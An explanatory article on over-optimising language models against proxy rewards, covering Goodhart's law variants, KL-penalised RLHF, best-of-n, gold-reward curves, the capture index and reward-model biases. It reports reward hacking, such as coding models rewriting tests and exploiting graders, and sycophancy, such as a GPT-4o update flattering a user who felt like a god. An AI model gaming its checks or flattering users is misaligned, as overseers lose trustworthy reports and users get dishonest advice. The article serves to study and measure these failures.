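# Over-optimisation of language models against proxy metrics: length, engagement and reward-model scores

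## What a proxy reward is and why optimising it can go wrong

Over-optimisation of a language model means raising a score that stands in for quality past the point where quality itself stops improving. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. They cannot directly measure how well each of the many answers suits a person, so they use a substitute called a proxy reward. This might be the output of a second model that imitates human judgements, a user's thumbs-up, or the number of checklist items an answer meets. The proxy usually tracks quality well enough to be useful. But training optimises only the proxy, so it can reinforce changes that raise the proxy even when they make the answers worse.

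In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. When a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful" and spoke of "identity as God". Such praise does not help a person in that state of mind. In *Lecture 9* of a course on reward-based training, Lambert retells OpenAI's account that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had fed one of the rewards, which overpowered the others. Benchmarks looked good and users preferred the new version in A/B tests, but expert testers said it felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release. The favourable scores were for the update as a whole, not this one reply, but they rose while the model became worse at giving honest advice.

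### From comparisons to a score

People compare two answers more easily than they grade one, so annotators usually see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. A reward model turns these choices into numbers: it takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

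P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The chance that an annotator picks A over B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

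### Two ways to raise the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself. In this setting the model is a policy, written π: a probability distribution over the answers to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective:

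maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures that movement in nats. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers that the new policy generates. The coefficient λ, which many papers write as β, sets the penalty per nat. The smaller λ is, the more the score dominates the objective and the further the policy can move from π₀.

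This objective has an exact solution, which the economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score; Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training approximates this solution.

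Best-of-n leaves the model alone. It draws n answers y₁, …, yₙ from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score:

chosen answer = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ)

This too produces a new distribution over answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute its distance from the reference policy as

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

which gives about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. The distance grows only with the logarithm of n, so each further nat costs almost three times as many draws.

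### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

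**Regressional.** Suppose that the score is true quality plus random error. The best-scoring of a hundred drafts is then partly good and partly lucky. Gao and colleagues write down the expected quality when quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

E[quality | score] = mean quality + (score − mean score) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean is on average only 2 points better than the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly mild here because expected quality still rises with the score, but that depends on the shape of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality become negatively correlated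 among the top scores. A reward model that is occasionally very wrong can therefore be more dangerous to optimise than one that is often slightly wrong.

In the **extremal** variant, optimisation moves the answers into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may score length highly without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any the annotators compared. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the extremal variant either to a rule that was always too simple, though accurate enough in the observed range, or to a real change in the relationship beyond that range. *Embedded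 Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal cases to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

In the **causal** variant, a feature can correlate with quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds no information. Gao and colleagues also use this example, which shows that overlong answers can have two origins. They apply the label "causal" more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant, who reserve it for interventions. Under the stricter definition, picking the longest of several existing drafts is selection, which falls under the first two variants, while training a policy to write longer answers is causal because it changes the thing being measured.

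In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own aims acts on the measure. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as doubtful history. A coding model does something similar when it is rewarded for passing a set of tests and rewrites the tests. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones. Since then, Wang and colleagues have listed test rewriting among the typical patterns of reward hacking in agentic coding, and Lambert has described models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

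### Reward-model error, over-optimisation and reward hacking

These terms overlap in the literature but mean different things. Ordinary reward-model error is a wrong score on a given answer, and it exists before anyone optimises against the score. Lambert, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, names two sources of this error. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences exactly, or it may have fitted chance patterns in a finite set of comparisons.

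Over-optimisation concerns how far training or selection has gone. Gao and colleagues use the word for optimising so much against a learned proxy that the true objective suffers. They tracked the true objective's rise and fall with a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy still scores well on fresh prompts by the proxy, and the decline shows up only under a different measure of quality.

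Reward hacking concerns the means: the policy earns proxy reward in ways that do not serve the purpose of the reward. A policy can pad its answers while their average quality is still rising, so hacking may begin before over-optimisation does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

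J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), which the owner values at 2 points. Whether leaving something out of a reward is harmful can therefore depend on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

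The condition is much stricter for policies that choose at random among actions, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Even a proxy that ranks all single answers correctly can fail. For example, three answers might have true values of 0, 2 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1. A policy that gives the worst or the best answer with equal probability averages 1.5 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

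The definition is so strict that practically every reward model in use counts as hackable, which limits its use for judging any one of them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, since training may never find the harmful change. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) propose a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

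### A worked example with three answers

Gans gives a small numerical example in which one prompt has three possible answers. The proxy is 0.6 times an answer's quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward but that doesn't help the user.

| Answer | Probability before training | Quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
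| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The bad answer has the highest score, by 0.02. This hardly matters before training, when average quality is 0.743 and proxy and quality correlate at about 0.88 across the reference policy's answers. Gans works out this starting point and the limit as λ approaches zero. The rows in between follow from the formula for the exact solution.

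| λ | Good | Fair | Bad | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation mainly replaces fair answers with good ones, because the proxy scores good answers far above fair ones and bad answers only slightly above good ones. Once fair answers have almost disappeared, the policy can gain more proxy reward only by replacing good answers with bad ones. As λ falls from 0.035 to 0.005, the average proxy reward rises by 0.015 while average quality falls by 0.31. Below about λ = 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. The proxy therefore meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of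 hackable, despite its high correlation with quality at the start.

Best-of-n has the same problem even without any training, because it returns a bad answer whenever the draws include one. Average quality is 0.84 with 4 draws and 0.76 with 16. It falls below the starting level at 19 draws and reaches 0.47 at 100.

### Why accuracy on ordinary answers does not protect

Developers commonly check a reward model by the share of comparisons it gets right. The one in Gans's example would pass. It correctly orders 92% of pairs of different answers from the reference policy, because nearly all of those pairs consist of a good answer and a fair one. Optimisation changes the answers the reward model has to score. At λ = 0.005, nearly all pairs consist of a good answer and a bad one, and the same reward model gets practically all of those wrong.

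The change is systematic. The average error under the trained policy equals the average error under the reference policy after weighting each answer by π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), which in the exact solution is exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x). This weight rises with the score, and an answer that the reward model overrates has a higher score than it deserves. At λ = 0.005, the bad answer's weight is about 35, so an error that affected one answer in fifty before training now affects two in three.

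A correlation between proxy and true reward measured on the reference policy's output gives no information about answers that policy never produces. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows that requiring the two to correlate places no constraint on the true reward of such answers. Language models seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect on a test, because an answer that turns up once in a million draws will probably be missing from any set of comparisons that annotators could label. If that answer scores 0.1 higher than the usual one, it becomes the more likely of the two once λ drops below about 0.007.

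## Measuring whether training has gone too far

A reward model that does well on ordinary answers can still fail on the answers the policy produces later in training, so developers have to measure quality as the policy changes. They need a second measure that is better and more expensive than the proxy, which researchers call the gold reward. It can come from human raters, a larger reward model or, where questions have known answers, the share that the policy gets right. A gold model should preferably come from a different model family than the proxy, because models with the same pretraining may overrate the same answers.

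The developer sets aside a few hundred prompts that play no part in training. At regular checkpoints the policy answers all of them, and both rewards score the same answers. Subtracting the starting policy's average makes both curves begin at zero, and dividing each reward by its standard deviation on one common set of answers puts them in the same unit. The developer then plots both against

d = √KL

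where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference policy. Against d, Gao and colleagues found, proxy reward rises in roughly a straight line, which makes a bend in the gold curve easy to see. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a reason for the square root. In their model the rewards of candidate answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a policy K nats from the reference can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K).

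Best-of-n has no checkpoints, so the number of draws takes their place. One large pool of N answers per prompt is enough for the whole curve. If the developer ranks the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest, the answer at rank i wins a random draw of n answers with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward for every n up to N.

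The proxy and gold reward curves usually diverge well before training does any harm. If the gold reward is still rising, even more slowly than the proxy, the answers are still getting better. The point to stop training is where the gold curve flattens, because further training raises only the proxy reward.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues ran an early version of this check with people as the gold measure. They trained several summarising policies against one reward model, varied the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores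 correlated negatively with the labellers' preferences.

Collecting enough human ratings to fit a curve to this effect would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. For each pair of answers, the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the KL penalty to zero in their main reinforcement-learning runs.

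Studies of this kind usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

In both kinds of optimisation, gold reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the averages well:

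best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The logarithm is natural. The a term describes the initial gain, and the b term describes the loss that eventually overtakes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the prediction held. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not trust it when d is very small.

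The curves average over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about a pothole, and both scores were high.

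Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with proxy size while b shrank, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline in gold reward. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve gold reward, but using 8,000 different comparisons did.

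Gao and colleagues found almost the same over-optimisation in policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although they had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL and ended with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

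Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a very small change can greatly alter behaviour. The KL at which best-of-n starts to over-optimise therefore doesn't tell us where reinforcement learning will start to do so. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

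### Finding the peak

The top of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, so

d at the peak = a / (2b), gold reward at the peak = a² / (4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope of ad − bd·log d is a − b·log d − b. Setting it to zero gives

d at the peak = exp(a/b − 1), gold reward at the peak = b · exp(a/b − 1)

The exponential makes the second peak hard to forecast from early checkpoints. Raising a/b from 3 to 4 moves the peak from a d of 7.4 (55 nats) to a d of 20 (about 400 nats), so a modest error in the fitted constants can put the predicted stopping point several times too far out.

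Gao and colleagues use the same formula to estimate how much fresh labels could help. They calculate that retraining the reward model on new comparisons at k evenly spaced points in d would raise the final gold reward by b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same each time and that the distances add up. They did not test this, and expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

An invented best-of-n example with a = 1 and b = 0.25 shows the shape of the curve. The KL column uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

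| Draws (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Anything from about 30 to about 1,000 draws gives at least 95% of the best possible gold reward, so the exact peak matters little here, and the lower end of the range is the sensible choice because it needs less computation. Going from 16 draws to 147 takes nine times as much computation and raises gold reward by 0.10.

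The KL values in this table are upper bounds. Many papers treated the formula behind them as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the true divergence can be smaller but never larger. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better answer almost every time. Always returning it would give a KL of log 2, about 0.69 nats, so the true KL never exceeds that, while the formula's value grows without limit.

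The formula is inaccurate when the same answer appears more than once among the draws, because choosing between identical answers does not change the policy. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 1,000 draws and a δ of one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. Long free-form answers are usually improbable enough for the formula to be accurate. On yes-or-no questions, or any prompt with a few likely answers, it places best-of-n too far to the right on the plot. Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate for such cases, computed from n and the probability that the reference policy gives to the chosen answer.

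### How the amount of preference data moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues took up that question. In their model, a policy K nats from the reference, guided by M comparisons, can gain at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement. The useful KL budget therefore grows very slowly with data, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

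The experiment to test the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 draws for each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward was very close to linear in √log M (R² of 0.992). A line in log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the data do not determine the exact form for that proxy, but they do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers from the reference policy and involved no human labels, so it is still unknown whether the budget applies to a policy in training.

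### The capture index

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, built a testbed in which reinforcement learning does change the policy. It uses three small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers first trained all three on the same conversations to answer instructions, and used the resulting models as reference policies. They built the proxy reward models from the same three base models.

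The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection, with 20,000 used for the reward models, 10,000 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for evaluation. Each reference policy wrote two answers to every reward-modelling prompt, and the gold reward sorted them into 111,515 labelled pairs. The gold reward was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1.

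The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen and Llama policies against the Qwen and Llama proxies in all four combinations, three times each. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so they trained it on 3,000 pairs and the Llama proxy on 20,000, which brought both to 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. Each run lasted 600 steps, and at each step the policy generated eight answers to each of 64 prompts. Every ten steps the policy also answered 500 evaluation prompts, and both the proxy and the gold models scored those answers.

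Their summary figure is the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

The ratio is the share of the proxy-reward gain without a matching gain in gold reward. At 0, gold reward has risen as much as proxy reward, at 1 it has not risen at all, and above 1 it has fallen below its starting level. A negative value means gold reward rose more than proxy reward. The ratio becomes erratic when proxy reward has barely moved, so the researchers compute it only for proxy gains of at least a quarter of a standard deviation.

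| Policy and proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was unconfirmed. The Llama policies did worse with either proxy, which Wang, Du and colleagues attribute to a weaker starting policy that left less real quality to gain. The two proxies were equally accurate, and each policy's final values were nearly the same with both.

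The capture index covers the whole run, so real gains in the early steps can hide what happens later. In the first run of the Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, the index was 0.07 at step 50 and still only 0.39 at step 600, although gold reward had peaked at step 370 and almost all the proxy gain after the curve flattened was unconfirmed. The same happens in the invented best-of-n case. If its proxy reward rises by exactly d, the index is 0.34 at 16 draws, 0.50 at the peak and only 0.61 at 1,000 draws. A policy can therefore be past its best while its index is well below 1. Also computing the index over a recent stretch of training solves this, provided the proxy has moved enough in that stretch.

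Noise can also make gold scores appear to peak and then fall when there is no true decline. If a developer treats the highest of many noisy scores as the peak, later scores are bound to be lower. In simulations without any true decline, Wang, Du and colleagues found that this method produced an average false fall of 0.09 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints before picking the peak reduced the false fall to 0.02.

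### Why gold reward levelled off in one experiment and fell in others

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, whereas in the twelve runs of the 2026 testbed it stayed within 0.10 standard deviations of its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.005. Gao and colleagues' main runs had no penalty. With a penalty, moving another nat benefits the policy only if the added proxy reward exceeds the added penalty, so the policy tends to settle before gold reward starts to fall steeply. Gao and colleagues' own tests with a penalty fit this account. In those tests, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

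There is little direct evidence of the penalty's effect, though. Gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations with a looser penalty of 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. These were single runs, and 0.067 is within the range of the twelve ordinary runs. The penalty also did not keep the policies close to their reference policies, since they ended between 112 and 261 nats away. The experiments also differ in their models, proxy sizes and training algorithms. The penalty probably explains much of the plateau, but nobody has shown that the plateau would last through a run of several thousand steps.

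Other recent runs did not level off. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on pairs of stories that a judge model had ranked. They used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward score. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) had already fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The gold measure was an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, computed from a larger judge's comparisons. In one run it rose to 803 and then fell to 501, even though the training objective tied the policy to a reference model.

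The judge in that run had been trained to match the larger judge and did so on 83% of story pairs. An untrained version matched it on only 60%, yet the policy trained against that version was rated 542 after the same number of steps. A developer who tested only the final checkpoints would have concluded that the more accurate judge was worse to train against, and missed the checkpoint rated 803.

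The fall can also come very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning that used correct answers as its gold measure, reports that between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, average proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. Results on so few questions can vary a lot by chance, but chance does not explain the decline. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

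The logged KL at step 45 was 0.007 nats. Training software often reports KL per token rather than for the whole answer, and 0.007 nats per token would be almost 3 nats over 400 tokens. A developer has to know which of the two a KL limit refers to before using one from someone else's experiment.

### How far to trust the gold measure

The gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and human intentions. Their riddle gives a small example of the second gap. The expected answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the pothole at 0.55. If the proxy and gold models share a mistake like this, both curves rise together and the plot shows no sign of over-optimisation.

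The most direct test of a gold model is to compare its choices with people's, but people also disagree with each other. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, trained labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A gold model that agrees with people 75% of the time on a similar task may therefore be doing about as well as another person would.

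A test of whether a gold judge agrees with people should include answers from late checkpoints, especially those on which proxy and gold disagree, because agreement measured on other answers may not hold for these. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but they warn that this does not establish its reliability on stories from an optimised policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones. On summaries from the models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

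Comparing a gold reward model with a judge from another model family is cheaper than collecting new human ratings. Wang, Du and colleagues' two gold models agreed with each other on 91% of 444 test pairs. Two judges from Google's Gemma family, which supplied neither the policies nor the gold models, agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86%. This check was useful because the Qwen-based gold model rated Qwen answers about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did. However, it involved no new human ratings, and models from different families may still share a bias towards confident or well-formatted answers.

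A judge that compares two answers should see them in both orders. The two Gemma judges contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times on 15% and 17% of reference pairs. A third judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, did so on 24%. It agreed with the gold reward on 87% of the pairs it decided consistently, but on only about 79% of all pairs when each contradiction counted as half an agreement. Leaving out contradictory verdicts can therefore make a judge look better than it is.

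Easy test cases also make judges look better than they are. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether software agents have completed tasks on a computer, found that on its full set, a strong judge scored only about 3 percentage points higher than one costing 42 times less. On the hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% and the best judge costing under $3 reached 57.0%. The stronger judge cost about $100 for one pass through the full set. At that price, a developer can afford to score a few hundred answers at each checkpoint but not the millions that training produces. This explains the interest in using the policy's own probabilities to decide when to stop training.

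Even a good gold measure is no longer independent once training uses it. Wang, Du and colleagues mixed gold scores into the training reward in some runs, and for those runs they used the Gemma judges' verdicts as the main result. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gold score creates a weaker form of the same problem, because it favours whatever the gold model overrates. The chosen checkpoint should therefore be evaluated by people, or by a judge that had no part in the choice, on prompts that the developer has not used before.

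## Checking what a reward model favours before training on it

The gold curve reveals over-optimisation only after the training run. Developers can find some defects earlier by testing which features of an answer raise the reward model's score without making the answer better. Simply comparing answers with and without headers, for example, doesn't isolate the effect of the headers, because the answers with headers may also be longer, better organised or more accurate.

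### The deletion test

A deletion test removes one feature from an answer, keeps the rest, and records how far the score falls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, call the average fall the feature's price:

price of a feature = average of [score of the answer − score of the answer without the feature]

They wrote rules that find and strip headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. They then scored 18,537 answers that contained both kinds of formatting, written by policies already trained against the proxy. The drops in score below are in standard deviations.

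| Removed | Fall in proxy score | Fall in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

If the proxy added a fixed amount for each kind of formatting, removing both headers and list markers would lower the score by 0.202. The score actually fell 2.4 times as much. Removing list markers lowered it by only 0.028 while the headers were still there, but by 0.311 once the headers had gone. The two kinds of formatting partly substitute for each other, so a developer who removes only one will underestimate how much the proxy rewards formatting as a whole. When the researchers removed both, they also joined the lines of each list into a paragraph, which may account for some of the extra fall.

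Comparing the proxy scores with the gold scores gives conflicting diagnoses. Removing only the headers and bold text lowered the gold score more than the proxy score, as if the proxy undervalued them. Removing all the formatting lowered the proxy score more than twice as much as the gold score, as if the proxy overvalued it. A developer should therefore delete related features together as well as one at a time.

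The test works only for features that a rule can remove without changing the rest of the answer. It does not work for length, because shortening an answer also removes content.

### Defects differ from model to model

Wang, Du and colleagues measured how much different behaviours contributed to their policies' gain in unconfirmed reward (proxy reward minus gold reward) during training. They used eight rules, each removing one behaviour from the trained policies' answers. A behaviour's share is the average fall in unconfirmed reward when it is removed, divided by the average gain in unconfirmed reward over the reference policy.

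Formatting accounted for 35% of the gain when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, but only 8% when the Llama policy did. Under the Llama reward model, which was equally accurate, formatting accounted for at most 4% of the gain and lists of external resources for about 5%. A list of defects found in one reward model is therefore a poor guide to another, and may not hold for the same reward model with a different policy.

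The shares also change during training. For the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, the formatting share was −20% at step 100, which means removing formatting would have increased the unconfirmed reward. It reached 35% only by step 600. Best-of-n selection from the reference policy showed no formatting effect, so a test on the untrained policy's answers would have missed it.

Together, the eight rules explained only 6% to 30% of the unconfirmed gain. The researchers separately estimated the share associated with length by comparing answers of different lengths that three training runs gave to the same prompt. That share was 14% to 30%, but the estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. At least half of the gain therefore came from something else.

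To find behaviours that nobody had thought to list, Wang, Du and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. A judge model described how the answers differed in 228 such pairs, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 25 categories. A developer can use this method to decide which deletion rules to write.

### Biases in recent reward models

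In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent, high-scoring reward models and an older, weaker one built on the language model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a version of the correct one stretched to about 480. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long.

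They then tried to remove the bias from inside the model. A reward model converts each answer into a vector of internal activations, h, from which it computes the score. The researchers took the difference between the average vectors for long and short correct answers, scaled it to unit length to get a direction p, and removed the part of every vector that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after this removal.

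| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa scored 83.7% by favouring long answers, and without that bias it did no better than guessing. The four recent models had the opposite bias and often rated a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated against verbosity. Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of these models and hardly changed their accuracy on short answers. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

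Four other biases also persist:

- **Overconfidence.** Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. Removing the matching direction brought the penalty close to zero.
- **Sycophancy.** The researchers took questions that a reward model got right and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
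- **Position.** Accuracy depended on where the correct answer stood in a list of options. Removing the position directions helped some models but not others.
- **Writing style.** Scores correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was about 0.1, although some individual ones reached 0.2 to 0.4.

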